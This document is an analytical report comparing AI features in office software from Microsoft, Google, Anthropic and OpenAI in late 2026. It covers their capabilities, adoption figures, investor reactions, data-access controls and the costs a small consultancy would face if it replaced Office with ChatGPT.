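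Technology Record's *Copilot’s agentic capabilities now generally available across Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint* gives Microsoft's figures for satisfaction, which had risen by 21% in Word, 65% in Excel and 25% in PowerPoint. Excel's larger increase may partly reflect a low starting point. For example, if 40 in 100 users had been satisfied in Excel and 60 in 100 in Word, these increases would bring the numbers to 66 and about 73, with Excel still behind Word.

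None of these figures measures time saved. To measure it, a company could give Copilot to a randomly chosen half of a group of similar employees and have everyone prepare the same kind of report for several weeks. As in the comparison of decks suggested earlier, the company would also need to use judges who do not know which reports involved AI and count the time spent on corrections, because an employee who gets a draft in five minutes but spends an hour finding a wrong total may not have saved any time.

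Some Microsoft shareholders have sued the company, alleging that it misled investors with overly positive claims about Copilot and the OpenAI partnership (Okemwa, 2026, *Shareholders say Microsoft’s AI story doesn’t match reality as Azure's growth plateaus*). The shareholders want compensation, and their allegation, reported in June, predates the growth that Nadella described in October. It is still a good reason to ask for totals as well as percentages.

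### Microsoft's response to Pages and Slides

Microsoft announced Office in Copilot on 25 September, four days before DevDay (Hardawar, 2026, *Microsoft's Copilot app adds Office, natural coding and automation*). The announcement was therefore not a reaction to the launch, although Microsoft may well have expected a launch, since the press had already reported that OpenAI was working on office tools.

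Microsoft came closest to replying on 17 November at Ignite, its conference for business customers. Nadella called Copilot "the new operating system for work" and presented Workspaces, the shared areas for teams and their agents, as a "true multiplayer form factor". Altman had made much the same argument for Space seven weeks earlier. Microsoft had already described Workspaces in its October update, and such a product usually takes longer than a month to build, so the two companies probably reached the idea separately.

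Microsoft and OpenAI disagree more about files. Spataro acknowledged in September that people would increasingly build small applications to get a job done, but said that documents, spreadsheets and decks "aren't going anywhere". Office in Copilot puts the chat and the file in one window, but users still work on a file. OpenAI's page, by contrast, exists only in Space.

Nadella opened the Ignite keynote by apologizing for a failure the week before that had taken down Outlook and Teams around the world. The outage reminded customers who were considering an alternative to Microsoft 365 how much they depend on it.

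### How investors reacted

Some investors noticed the conflict at once. Nix (2026) asked in *Microsoft-Aktie*, a 30 September article in the German magazine Der Aktionär, whether Microsoft's largest AI partner was becoming a rival.

Any damage to the share price did not last. *Microsoft's wild ride* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by 14 October, two weeks after DevDay, the shares had reached a record and Microsoft was worth just over $4 trillion. Bishop linked the recovery, which had begun in late June, to Azure's 43% growth. The shares rose again after the October results, and *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports Azure growth of 48%. Good news about Azure could have hidden some concern about Office, so the record price does not prove that investors dismissed Pages.

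Investors did react when Anthropic launched a spreadsheet editor. On 10 November Microsoft's shares fell by more than 3% during the day and closed 2.2% lower, according to 凤凰网's *微软股价跳水，Anthropic上市前夕推出AI办公套件* (2026). International Business Times' *Microsoft Stock Fell After Anthropic Launches Claude Sheets to Rival Excel* (2026) also attributed the fall to the launch. If Microsoft was still worth about $4 trillion, a 2.2% fall reduced its market value by roughly $88 billion. A one-day fall can have several causes, but investors do seem to take AI companies' office software seriously.

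Microsoft's shares have also reacted badly to reports of weak sales at OpenAI, which makes it harder to see Pages as simply a threat. On 8 October, Microsoft was among the technology companies whose shares came under pressure after OpenAI cut its revenue forecast to $50 billion, according to Schlegel's *OpenAI-Bericht schockt KI-Szene* (2026). In early December, Microsoft fell by more than 3% after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stalled below its internal target, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets* (2026). An investor who worried only about losing Office customers to ChatGPT would have welcomed both reports, so the falls suggest that investors were more worried that OpenAI might buy less from Azure.

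## Gemini in Google Workspace

Google develops the Gemini models and runs Docs, Sheets, Slides, Drive and Gmail, so it can put its own AI in its office software without a contract like the one between Microsoft and OpenAI. Several people could edit a Google document at once long before OpenAI offered the same in Pages. Google has spent 20 years trying to win customers from Office, with limited success.

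### What Gemini does in each application

In Docs, the user describes a document and Gemini writes a formatted first draft. *Reimagining content creation with Gemini in Google Docs, Sheets, Slides, and Drive* (Kim, 2026) gives the example of a marketing plan based on past campaigns. Gemini finds the details in the user's files, emails and chats, and can also search the web. It can copy the format of an existing document, which would suit a company whose reports all follow one layout.

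When a user asks Gemini to improve a draft, its suggested edits stay private until the user accepts them. This is safer in a shared document than a direct rewrite, because the user can reject a wrong figure before colleagues see it.

In Sheets, Gemini can build a whole spreadsheet from a description. For a profit-and-loss dashboard, it proposes a plan for the user to approve, then collects the data and adds tables and charts. It can also work out a staff rota that maximises profit given people's availability and skills.

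Google reported in March that Gemini in Sheets had completed 70.48% of the tasks in SpreadsheetBench, a public test of spreadsheet work, and described this as close to the ability of a human expert. The figure was nine months old by December and a newer model may do better, but a finance department would still have to check the formulas.

The Fill with Gemini feature completes columns in a table. Given a list of customer messages, it can mark each one as praise or a complaint and draft a reply. Google says this is nine times faster than typing, based on a study in which 95 people filled 100 cells. Kim gives no error rate. Suppose typing takes 18 minutes and Gemini takes two. Spending five seconds checking each of the 100 cells would reduce the time saved from 16 minutes to about eight.

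On 30 June, Google (2026) announced that Gemini in Slides could now make a full deck from one prompt. The user can attach files from Drive and an older deck whose style Gemini should copy, then answers any questions Gemini asks about tone or audience. The user can edit the outline before Gemini makes the slides, when wrong claims are still easy to remove. Since 30 October, users have also been able to change several slides or a whole deck with one prompt, according to HelenTech's *Google スライドの Gemini、複数スライドやプレゼンテーション全体を 1 つのプロンプトでまとめて編集可能に* (2026).

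In Drive, users can ask questions about their files and save selected sources as a project. The March features for Docs, Sheets and Drive had left beta by 22 April, according to Android Authority's *Google's big Gemini-powered Workspace upgrades are out of beta* (2026).

Until September, users had to be in Docs to make a document with Gemini and in Sheets to make a spreadsheet. Google has since removed that restriction (*Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace*, 2026). Someone reading a long email thread can now ask Gemini for a brief in Gmail's side panel, and Gemini saves it in Drive as a Google Doc. At launch, this worked only in English and only on certain plans, including Business Standard and Plus, their Enterprise equivalents, and the AI Pro and Ultra plans for individuals.

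Gemini can also use information from outside Google. In September, Google (2026) connected it to seven other products, including Salesforce, Asana and HubSpot. The connections are on by default for users with Gemini, but administrators can switch them off. Slack is not among the seven, so the online-shop team in the earlier examples could not use these connectors to read its project channel.

Users can automate recurring tasks in Google's Workspace Studio by building "flows". Google said on 9 September that flows would "soon" be able to use the new functions for making documents and slides. At that point, a flow could not yet write a complete status report every Friday. OpenAI had scheduled tasks but had not yet released Pages.

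### A brief and a deck from the same folder

Suppose the online-shop team keeps the notes from six meetings, its tracker and last quarter's board deck in one Google Drive folder. A director wants a two-page project brief and five slides.

With Gemini, the lead opens the folder in Drive and asks for a brief with goals, milestones and next steps. Gemini saves the brief as a Google Doc. The lead corrects it, then opens the side panel in Docs and asks for five slides in the style of last quarter's deck. *Less switching, more flow* (Daley, 2026) describes turning a strategy brief into an editable deck for an executive review in the same way.

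With ChatGPT, the lead first connects a Google Drive account or uploads the files. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* suggests a similar request, to find a project brief in Drive and summarise the next steps. ChatGPT may ask for approval before reading anything. Where the workspace allows a choice, the settings include "Always ask" and "Allow read actions", which lets ChatGPT read without asking each time. The lead then has ChatGPT Work turn the notes into a page, corrects it, and asks for a deck in Space.

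| | Gemini in Workspace | ChatGPT with Space |
|---|---|---|
| Where the notes are | Drive | Drive, or copies that the lead uploads |
| What the AI can read | Files the lead can open, plus emails and chats from sources that the lead or an administrator has selected | Files the connected account can open, plus any uploads |
| What the lead must do first | Have an eligible plan | Have Space, then connect Drive or upload the files |
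| What the lead must do along the way | Ask for the brief, correct it, ask for the deck and answer any questions | Approve access if asked, ask for the page, correct it and ask for the deck |
| Where the results are | Drive, as a Google Doc and a Google Slides deck | Space, as a page and a deck |
| Who can open the results | Anyone the lead shares them with, including people with free Google accounts | People with permission and a paid ChatGPT plan that has Space |

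The work is much the same in both products, apart from connecting Drive. They differ more afterwards, when the director wants to open the brief. Google's version is already next to the notes, under the company's usual sharing rules. The lead could get the same result from OpenAI by asking Work for native Google files, but would then be using ChatGPT without Pages or Slides.

Google says that if a user can't open a document, Gemini can't read it for them. As with Pages and Copilot, this restriction protects the source file but not a new document that repeats figures from it.

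Projects in Drive avoid this problem by sharing a list of sources instead of a summary. Colleagues who open a project can see only the files they already have permission to open.

Gemini's access to email can also cause mistakes. If it searches the lead's inbox as well as the folder, an outdated launch date from an August email could end up in the brief. The lead can limit the sources to the folder, but Gemini would then miss a useful email from the payment company explaining the delay. Asking Gemini to list conflicting dates before it writes would be better than excluding the inbox.

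### The size of each company's audience

Google has the larger total, although the published figures measure different things. SQ Magazine reports that Google Workspace had more than 3 billion users and more than 11 million paying customers in 2025. The 3 billion presumably includes people who use only a free Gmail account, and Exploding Topics' *Google Workspace User Stats (2024)* gave the same figure a year earlier. A paying customer can be a company with five employees or 50,000, so the number of people with a paid seat cannot be calculated from the 11 million figure.

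A better measure of AI use in Workspace is the number of people who let Gemini take notes in their meetings. TechRepublic's *Google Workspace Adds 5 AI Upgrades That Could Change Daily Work* puts it at more than 110 million in a month, though many may never have asked Gemini to write a document.

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, a stricter count than Google's total, but users on the Free and Go plans still can't open a shared page. OpenAI could remove that limit at any time, and Pages could then reach far more people than most new document editors do.

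OpenAI's other advantage is that many people already work out their ideas in ChatGPT and can turn the conversation into a page without explaining everything again. Google introduced a similar function nearly a year before ChatGPT Slides. Its *Generate presentations in the Gemini app* (2025) announced on 28 October 2025 that the Gemini chatbot could make a deck from a prompt or an uploaded file. The user then exported the deck to Google Slides to work on it with others. Exporting adds a step but puts the deck in a program the team may already use.

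OpenAI therefore depends on people preferring to start in ChatGPT. Someone who has discussed a project there for three weeks has good reason to draft the brief there too, but an employee whose project material is mainly in emails and shared files has more reason to ask Gemini.

### Google's response to Pages and Slides

Google does not appear to have commented publicly on ChatGPT Pages or Slides. It released its features for creating documents from any Workspace application 20 days before DevDay, and its connectors to other companies' products 14 days before.

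Of Google's releases, the one on 30 October is the most likely to have been a reply to ChatGPT Slides, but it was probably already planned. It let users change a whole deck by prompting Gemini in Google Slides, much as they could with the prompt bar in ChatGPT Slides, which had come out two weeks earlier. Google had said in March that users would be able to change generated presentations this way.

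### Twenty years of competition with Office

Google launched its office suite in 2006 as Google Apps, later renamed it G Suite, and now calls it Google Workspace. The research firm Gartner has measured the suite's market share several times, with very different results depending on which products it counted. Redmond Channel Partner (2013) reported the early figures, and CIO Dive reported the 2018 figure.

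| Year | Google's share | What Gartner counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | About 10% | Cloud-based office software with email and a word processor |
| 2009 | About 20% | The same |
| By April 2013 | Between 33% and 50% | The same |
| 2018 | 10.4%, against Microsoft's 87.5% | All email and authoring software, formerly called the office suite market |

Early figures for Google's market share left out the desktop version of Office, which most companies were still using, and some fast-growing markets such as China and India. Google did well among the few companies that had moved to the cloud, but after 12 years it had only about a tenth of the wider market. Its lower share in later figures therefore does not mean that it lost most of its customers after 2013.

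In *Should Microsoft Office 365 be Afraid of Google Workspace?*, Gartner analyst Craig Roth put Microsoft's share at almost 90% in 2020 and wrote that Google was gaining one or two percentage points a year. If Google had kept up that pace from 2018, it would have a share of about 18% to 26% in 2026. This is a projection, and a more recent count could be quite different.

SQ Magazine puts Google's share of office productivity tools at 50.34% and Microsoft 365's at 45.46%. These figures probably count websites or domains instead of paid seats. That would give a company with three employees the same weight as one with 80,000, which favours products popular with small businesses. Gartner's figures are a better guide to where companies spend their money.

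Companies stayed with Microsoft partly because they already had Office and their staff knew how to use it. eWeek's *Google Challenging Microsoft Office in the Cloud* reported that 83% of Office users were still on the 2010 version in September 2017, citing a survey by Spiceworks, a network for IT workers. Many companies evidently saw little reason even to upgrade Office, so Google had to persuade them to pay for a different product and retrain their staff.

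Microsoft also let companies move to the cloud gradually, keeping some email on their own servers and the rest in Office 365, whereas Google offered only a cloud service. An analyst told Computer Weekly that Google emphasised simplicity, with three licensing plans compared with about 50 from Microsoft. However, a company with old servers and thousands of mailboxes could find Microsoft's product easier to adopt, even though it was more complicated.

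Some of these obstacles are weaker now. More companies keep their documents online, and many of their employees are already familiar with ChatGPT. A survey by the consultancy Altman Solon found that customers were less loyal to their office suites than expected, despite being highly satisfied with them. But it also found that security was a top priority for buyers, which favours a supplier whose controls the IT department already knows.

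There is little sign that companies have switched from Office to Google Workspace for better AI. A Forrester analyst wrote in February 2024 that companies were not yet moving to Workspace to get Gemini. Google later included Gemini in its business plans without a separate charge, and Workspace revenue was growing by at least 10% a year at the end of 2025. Microsoft 365 was still growing by 17% in the autumn of 2026, so there was no large move away from Office.

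Companies can also use a competitor without giving up Microsoft Office. In the Spiceworks survey, 26% of companies used Google's office software, well above the 10.4% market share Gartner reported a year later. The two figures measure different things, but many of those companies presumably had Office as well. ChatGPT could spread the same way, with teams drafting in Pages while their employer keeps paying for Word.

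## Claude's tools for office work

Anthropic started with Microsoft's files and applications and added its own editors a year later. Its assistant, Claude, could create Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in September 2025. Claude Docs and Claude Slides, which closely resemble OpenAI's two editors, came out on 16 September 2026, 13 days before DevDay.

### From Office files to Claude's own editors

Individuals can use Claude on the Free plan or pay for Pro, Max or Ultra. Team and Enterprise are for organisations.

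| Product | Release dates | Plans in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| File creation | Preview on 9 September 2025; Free users from 11 February 2026 | All |
| Add-ins for Microsoft's applications | Excel beta on 24 November 2025; PowerPoint on 5 February 2026; general release of both, and of Word, on 7 May | All paid plans |
| Cowork, an agent for long tasks | Preview on 12 January 2026; general release on 9 April | All paid plans |
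| Docs and Slides | Beta on paid plans on 16 September 2026; out of beta on 8 October | All |
| Sheets, a spreadsheet editor | Beta on 10 November 2026 | All paid plans, but off in Enterprise until the organisation switches it on |

Most of these dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes*. *Anthropic's Claude AI Can Now Create Spreadsheets, Presentations, and More* (Johnivan, 2025) reported the first file tools, which initially went to Max, Team and Enterprise subscribers. Anthropic's *Claude can now create and edit files* gives examples such as a budget template with working formulas and a PDF report turned into slides. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Gets More Free Features as OpenAI Starts Showing Ads* (2026), Anthropic opened file creation to Free users two days after OpenAI said it was starting to show ads on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans.

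PoweredbyAI's *Anthropic’s Microsoft 365 Integration Expands With Claude for Excel, PowerPoint and Word* (2026) dates the general release of Claude's add-ins to 7 May, the day after the press reported that ChatGPT was coming to Excel. By then, Anthropic had been testing its Excel add-in with customers for more than five months. In the same announcement, it launched a public beta of an Outlook add-in, in which the user reviews every reply before sending it. Claude's add-ins require a paid plan, whereas ChatGPT's also work on the Free plan.

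Claude's Word add-in can make its edits as tracked changes, according to Anthropic's guide. It is unclear from OpenAI's documentation whether ChatGPT can do the same. Claude can also go through a document's comments one at a time, edit the passage each refers to and reply with a note on what it did. A lawyer could send the result to the other side of a negotiation without first working out what the AI had changed.

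### Cowork and its plugins

Cowork is Anthropic's counterpart to ChatGPT Work and shares its name with an agent in Microsoft's Copilot. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork expands to all paid plans on macOS and Windows* describes it as essentially a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for people who don't program. The first version ran only on Macs, in an isolated part of the user's computer, and could work directly on local files. Since July it has also run on Anthropic's servers, so a task can continue after the user closes the laptop.

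Anthropic's *Give Claude more* includes a demonstration similar to the weekly status page described earlier. Every Monday, Claude collects the previous week's web traffic and advertising figures, compares them with the week before and flags anything that moved by more than 10%. It puts the results in a seven-slide PowerPoint deck, which the user reviews before it goes out. That review is the deck's main advantage over a self-updating page in Space.

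In September, Anthropic stopped asking users to choose between chat and Cowork, starting with Pro and Max subscribers (*Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*). ChatGPT still has separate Chat and Work modes, so its users have to judge in advance how large a task is.

A plugin prepares Cowork for a particular job. It typically combines skills, much like those in Copilot, with connectors to the software the job requires. The plugin Anthropic released for manufacturers in November, for example, has 17 skills and four connectors for work such as drafting quotes and quality reports. Anthropic published its first 11 plugins as open source on 30 January 2026 so that companies could adapt them. Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) lists one for preparing and following up sales, one for financial modelling and one for reviewing legal documents and flagging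 compliance risks.

A month later, administrators could give each team its own collection of plugins. According to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, they can also see a record of which files Cowork read or changed and whether a person approved each action or it went through automatically. A company would need this record if it had to explain a wrong figure to its auditors.

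### Where the finished work stays

Anthropic now offers the same two options as OpenAI. Users can work in Microsoft's files with Claude in a side panel, or write in Claude's own editors and export the result. However, the two companies have focused their efforts differently.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Document editor | Docs, which exports to Word, PDF, Markdown (a plain-text format) and Google Docs | Pages, with no export format named |
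| Presentation editor | Slides, which exports to PowerPoint, PDF and Google Slides | ChatGPT Slides, which exports to the same three |
| Spreadsheet editor | Sheets, in beta | "Coming soon" in September |
| Lowest plan with a document editor | Free | Plus |
| Moving between Microsoft's applications | One conversation covers all the open files | The Word add-in cannot read other files on the computer |

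Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?* lists the export formats. Anthropic calls anything Claude makes that a user would want to keep or show to someone else an "artifact". Export to Word makes Claude Docs the easier of the two document editors to leave, which matters most to a consultant or lawyer whose clients expect Word files. As with ChatGPT Slides, the exported file is a separate copy.

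Docs and Pages are otherwise similar. Several people can type in a doc at once, and they can request an edit by mentioning @Claude in a comment. Digital Matters' *What Are Claude Docs and Slides?* (2026) found in October that Docs had no version history and that Team and Enterprise users could not share a doc outside their organisation. It recommends using both editors for drafts and exporting a document before sending it to a client or into formal review.

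Charts in a doc do not refresh by themselves, so a status report written in Docs would go out of date unless someone asked Claude for the latest figures. For information that has to stay current, Anthropic has a separate dashboard tool called Claude Data, which launched in October as Claude Dashboards. Each of its charts shows when it was last refreshed and the query behind it, according to Anthropic's *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026).

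People who open a shared artifact that reads from an app must connect their own account. This should prevent some of the leaks described earlier, because a colleague who can't open the salary spreadsheet couldn't load it through the artifact either. It would not protect salaries that Claude had already written into a doc.

Keeping finished work in Office files also protects a company if the AI becomes unavailable. Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from 12 June until 1 July. Other Claude models remained available, but even if they had not, people could still have opened and edited their Word and Excel files.

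### A budget and the deck that reports it

Anthropic demonstrates Claude on a finance manager's task, updating the staff budget for July to December with a new hiring plan and then correcting the board's slides. Claude first finds two versions of the hiring plan in the folder, notices that only the older one includes contractors, and asks which is official. The user chooses the newer plan and explains that the contractors have moved to the operations budget.

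In this example, an employee costs €6,000 a month and a contractor €5,000. The old plan had 50 employees and six contractors, and the new one has 54 employees:

- Old budget: (50 × €6,000 + 6 × €5,000) × 6 months = €1,980,000
- New budget: 54 × €6,000 × 6 months = €1,944,000

The manager opens the workbook in Excel and asks Claude to enter the new plan and mark every cell it changes. According to Anthropic's listing on Microsoft Marketplace, Claude can update assumptions without breaking the formulas, so the totals should recalculate. The manager checks the marked cells, then opens the deck in PowerPoint. Because the add-ins share one conversation, Claude already has the workbook changes, and the manager doesn't have to paste in a table. According to the listing, Claude also works within the company's template and makes charts with editable data. If it does both as advertised, it has an advantage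 over OpenAI's add-in, which may struggle with them.

The manager still has to read the slides carefully. The budget has fallen by €36,000, so Claude might reasonably write the headline "Staff costs fall 2%". But the six contractors still cost the company €180,000, which now appears in another department's budget. With them included, the company will spend €2,124,000, about 7% more than before. The headline would mislead the board even though every marked cell was correct. The manager could ask Claude to compare the two plans on the same basis, but would first have to notice the problem.

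Doing the whole job in Claude's own editors is possible but less attractive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Adds Shared Team Tools as Claude Data Leaves Beta* (2026) reports that Sheets supports several tabs, formulas and dropdown menus, and that Claude can mark its changes there too. The finished deck could be exported to PowerPoint. But Anthropic's guide lists no export format for Sheets, and a finance department with a working Excel model gains little by rebuilding it in a beta product.

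### How much people use these tools

Anthropic's most specific figure is its own count of more than 45 million docs, decks and designs that people made in Claude between 16 September and 8 October, or about two million a day. The figure counts items, not people or companies, so someone who asked for three versions of the same deck may have added three to the total. It would also include decks that nobody ever presented.

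The evidence about companies is vaguer. Anthropic indicated in The Decoder that people in marketing, finance and law who need reports, presentations and research use Cowork, but not how many. An Anthropic executive told Axios in January that Claude Code had brought in $1 billion in revenue. That shows Anthropic can sell to businesses, but Claude Code is for programmers, who have little need for a rival to PowerPoint.

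Anthropic's figures also leave out people who use Claude through Microsoft's Copilot. A company can learn more about whether its staff would use Claude from a trial than from worldwide totals, since administrators on the larger plans can see how many people use Cowork each day, week and month. It might find, for example, that 40 of 200 employees given access still use it weekly after three months.

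### The fall in software shares in early 2026

Investors took Cowork seriously long before there was much evidence that people were using it. Its launch rattled software stocks as investors considered what agents might do to office work, according to AI News Hub's *Anthropic Expands Claude Cowork With Enterprise Connectors and Plugins* (2026). At the time, Cowork was a research preview for Mac owners with a Max subscription, and Pro subscribers got access a few days later. It could hardly have taken many customers from any large software company, so investors must have been reacting to what it might do in future.

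They had some reason to worry, because many software companies charge for each person who uses their product. If Claude can prepare for a sales call or review a contract by collecting information from several programs, fewer employees may need to open those programs, and their employer may pay for fewer users. The plugins released at the end of January covered this kind of work.

But the plugins depend heavily on other companies' products. By late February, Cowork could connect to Google Drive, the electronic signature service DocuSign and the financial data provider FactSet. The Decoder's *Claude can now jump between Excel and PowerPoint on its own* reported that S&P Global and LSEG, which also sell financial data, had contributed their own plugins. These companies evidently expected to keep selling their data to people who read it through Claude. Claude is a greater threat to businesses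 that sell only a convenient interface for entering and viewing a customer's own information.

Microsoft's results so far give little support to the worst fears. Microsoft 365 was still growing quickly in September, eight months after the first plugins. But Microsoft's shares fell on the day Anthropic launched Sheets, another product in beta. Share prices are therefore a poor guide to whether customers are leaving Office, though they suggest investors think AI companies could eventually take some of those customers.

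### What Anthropic did after DevDay

Anthropic's Docs and Slides can't have been a response to Pages, because OpenAI had not yet announced its editors when Reuters' *Anthropic To Fold Claude AI Features into One Interface, Launches Document Tools* (2026) appeared on 17 September. Only OpenAI could have been reacting to the other company's launch that month, but the 13 days between the launches were far too short to build a document editor.

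Anthropic's announcement of 8 October looks more like a response. Nine days after DevDay, the company took Docs and Slides out of beta and made them available to everyone, including Free users. Anthropic attributed the move to improvements based on users' feedback. The move also gave a document editor to people whom OpenAI still excludes from Space.

On 21 October, Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet, an app in which Claude works as a proactive agent, to Pro and Max subscribers. Duet appears to compete with OpenAI's dots. Sheets followed in November, announced in *Claude Whiteboards, Claude Sheets, and Claude Data* (Anthropic, 2026), and gave Anthropic an editor for each of the three main kinds of Office file, while OpenAI had editors for two. The headline of Bonifacic (2026), *Anthropic takes on Google and Microsoft with Claude Sheets*, names the two established suppliers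 of office software but not OpenAI.

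## Whether a company could replace Office with ChatGPT

A hypothetical consultancy of 50 people inspects factories and advises their owners on saving energy. It writes about 40 reports a month, keeps its budgets and energy calculations in Excel, and presents its findings to clients in PowerPoint. One employee looks after IT two days a week. The company pays for Microsoft 365 and is considering switching to ChatGPT Business.

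| What the company needs | Whether ChatGPT supplies it in December 2026 | What else the company would need |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Yes, for drafts and internal reports | A word processor for formatted client reports |
| Decks | Yes | A way to check exported decks in PowerPoint |
| Spreadsheets | It can make and analyse them, but has no released editor | Excel, Google Sheets or a similar program |
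| Email and calendar | It can use existing accounts, but does not provide mailboxes | An email provider |
| Exact exchange of files with clients | Partly | Word and PowerPoint, if clients use them |
| Offline work | OpenAI has announced no offline mode for its editors | Programs installed on laptops |
| Retention and audit logs | On Enterprise | An Enterprise contract |
| Regional storage | On Enterprise, and gradually on Business | A check of where OpenAI processes the data |
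| Control by administrators | Yes, with more controls on Enterprise | Time to manage a second system, if Microsoft 365 stays |

### Documents, decks and the missing spreadsheet editor

OpenAI offers Pages and Slides to eligible Business customers, so the consultants could write a report together and build the client's deck from it. The final report is harder to produce, because it needs numbered pages and footnotes. ChatGPT Work can put the report in a Word file, but the consultants would still need a word processor to move a footnote by hand.

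Spreadsheets are the largest gap, because OpenAI had probably not released Sheets, its spreadsheet editor, by the start of December. OpenAI's release notes through 30 October do not announce Sheets, which Keverenge had listed as coming soon a month earlier. In mid-November, OpenAI's help centre had guides to Space, slides and the Excel add-in, but not to a spreadsheet editor. On 1 December, TechRepublic mentioned only pages and presentations when it described what Plus subscribers were getting.

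OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026) announces only an add-in, which a company could not use after cancelling Excel. Sacra's *OpenAI Turning ChatGPT Into Office Suite*, from a firm that researches private companies for investors, credits ChatGPT with built-in spreadsheet workflows, but it cites the March launch of this add-in.

ChatGPT can also analyse an uploaded workbook or make a new one. That would suit a consultant who wants a chart of a factory's electricity use, but it is a poor way to keep a budget. If the travel allowance rises from $4,000 to $4,500, a finance manager can type the new figure into Excel in seconds. In ChatGPT, the manager would have to describe the edit, wait for a new file and check that nothing else had changed.

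Another software maker could in principle fill the gap by putting a spreadsheet inside ChatGPT, because OpenAI has allowed plugins to include editors for supported file types since September. The consultancy would then depend on that company as well as on OpenAI.

### Email, client files and work without a connection

ChatGPT can work with email but does not replace the service that delivers it. According to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business*, ChatGPT can read a shared Outlook mailbox, move messages, send plain-text email from that mailbox, and create or cancel events on a shared calendar, if the company's Microsoft permissions allow it. When OpenAI introduced actions that write or change something in Microsoft's and Google's apps, it left them off until an administrator enabled them. In October, OpenAI added a similar connection to Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar.

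Each of these connections requires an account with another provider. If the consultancy cancelled Microsoft 365, it would have to move its 50 mailboxes to another email service before ChatGPT could read any new messages.

A company's choice of software also depends on the people it exchanges files with. A factory owner's lawyer might return a contract in Word with 30 tracked changes, and OpenAI has announced no way to review them in Pages. A client who will edit a deck may need its charts to remain editable after export.

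Some of the engineers write notes in factory basements with no signal, so they need an editor installed on their laptops, even if ChatGPT Work has already saved the files there.

### Records, audit logs and control by administrators

Suppose the consultancy's public-sector clients require it to keep project records for ten years. A shared page is a poor archive unless the consultancy can control how long OpenAI keeps it and who can delete it. OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* lists a custom data retention window among the Enterprise plan's features. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes a Compliance Platform through which Enterprise and education customers can obtain audit and compliance data.

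These logs are fairly thorough for conversations. For example, employees can lock a chat with a PIN to hide it from their normal history, but OpenAI still includes it in the company's compliance logs. OpenAI has said less about edits to documents. If the consultancy might have to prove who changed an energy-saving estimate from 12% to 21%, it should ask whether the logs record individual edits to a page and how long those records are kept.

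The Business plan gives administrators less control than Enterprise does. According to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*, they cannot disable shared links for the whole workspace, an option Enterprise customers have. People outside the workspace cannot open a shared chat, so the missing option mainly limits control over sharing among employees. OpenAI excludes Business data from model training by default.

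OpenAI's help centre gives two different answers on whether data can be exported from a Business workspace. One version of the article says it can't, while another says members can ask the workspace owner to make an export. Before the consultancy puts years of reports in Space, it should find out which answer is correct and whether an export would contain finished pages or only chats.

Regional storage also has exceptions. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists pages and spaces among the content it stores in a customer's chosen region for new workspaces set up with that option. According to OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored*, Business customers choose a region at checkout, but not all of them have the option yet. The choice covers storage but not where ChatGPT processes requests. OpenAI also keeps data for safety and abuse monitoring in the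 United States. A German client whose contract requires all processing to happen in the EU could therefore object even if every page were stored there.

In its notes for Enterprise customers through 26 October, OpenAI does not announce an end to the opt-in preview of sharing in Space. Administrators can control which roles may use each plugin, and can choose Microsoft sensitivity labels that stop ChatGPT from reading the Outlook emails that carry them. Blocking those emails reduces the risk of ChatGPT copying confidential material onto a shared page.

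Turning off sharing may not end access to pages that have already been shared. In the older Library, this setting only blocked new shares. If Space works the same way, an administrator who discovered a leak would also have to remove people's access to the page.

A company would also need to assign roles carefully, because permissions add up when a person belongs to several groups, according to IntuitionLabs' *ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026). If the interns' group can't use a plugin but a project group can, an intern in both can use it. OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* explains that a company can manage groups by hand, by rules or through the system it already uses for employee accounts.

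The part-time administrator would have to learn all this alongside Microsoft's controls, unless the company left Microsoft. Some of the tools are quite new. OpenAI announced only on 12 November that administrators of Business organisations could change a user's email address, according to *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes.

### What five choices would cost

The calculations below use US prices before tax for customers who commit to a year, as announced by July 2026. Microsoft 365 Business Standard, which includes the desktop applications and email, costs $14 per user per month from that July. Copilot Business, for companies with fewer than 300 users, costs another $21. Google Workspace Business Standard also costs $14 and includes Gemini.

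OpenAI cut the price of a ChatGPT Business seat from $25 to $20 in April 2026. It has since split these seats into Standard and Premium, and the calculation assumes that a Standard seat still costs $20. Any of these prices may have changed by December, and resellers often give discounts, so a buyer would get a more accurate result by using its own quotes.

| Choice | Monthly cost for 50 people | What it lacks |
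|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 alone | 50 × $14 = $700 | Copilot's full features in the Office applications |
| Microsoft 365 with Copilot | 50 × ($14 + $21) = $1,750 | Space and its self-updating pages |
| Microsoft 365 with ChatGPT Business | 50 × ($14 + $20) = $1,700 | One set of permissions for all the company's work |
| Google Workspace | 50 × $14 = $700 | Microsoft's own applications and support for Excel macros |
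| ChatGPT Business alone | 50 × $20 = $1,000 | A spreadsheet editor, mailboxes and offline editing |

ChatGPT Business alone costs $300 a month more than Microsoft 365 alone and meets fewer of the consultancy's needs. The consultancy would also need an email service. Microsoft's cheapest business plan, Business Basic, includes mailboxes and costs $7 per user, which would raise the total to $1,350. But that plan also includes Word, Excel and PowerPoint on the web, so the consultancy would still be an Office customer.

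Price hardly affects the choice between Copilot and ChatGPT as an addition to Microsoft 365, because the difference is $50 a month for the whole company.

A company can buy AI for only some of its employees. If 12 of the 50 employees write most of the reports, giving ChatGPT only to them brings the total to 50 × $14 + 12 × $20 = $940. But the other 38 could not open a page in Space, so the writers would have to send them Word files or PDFs.

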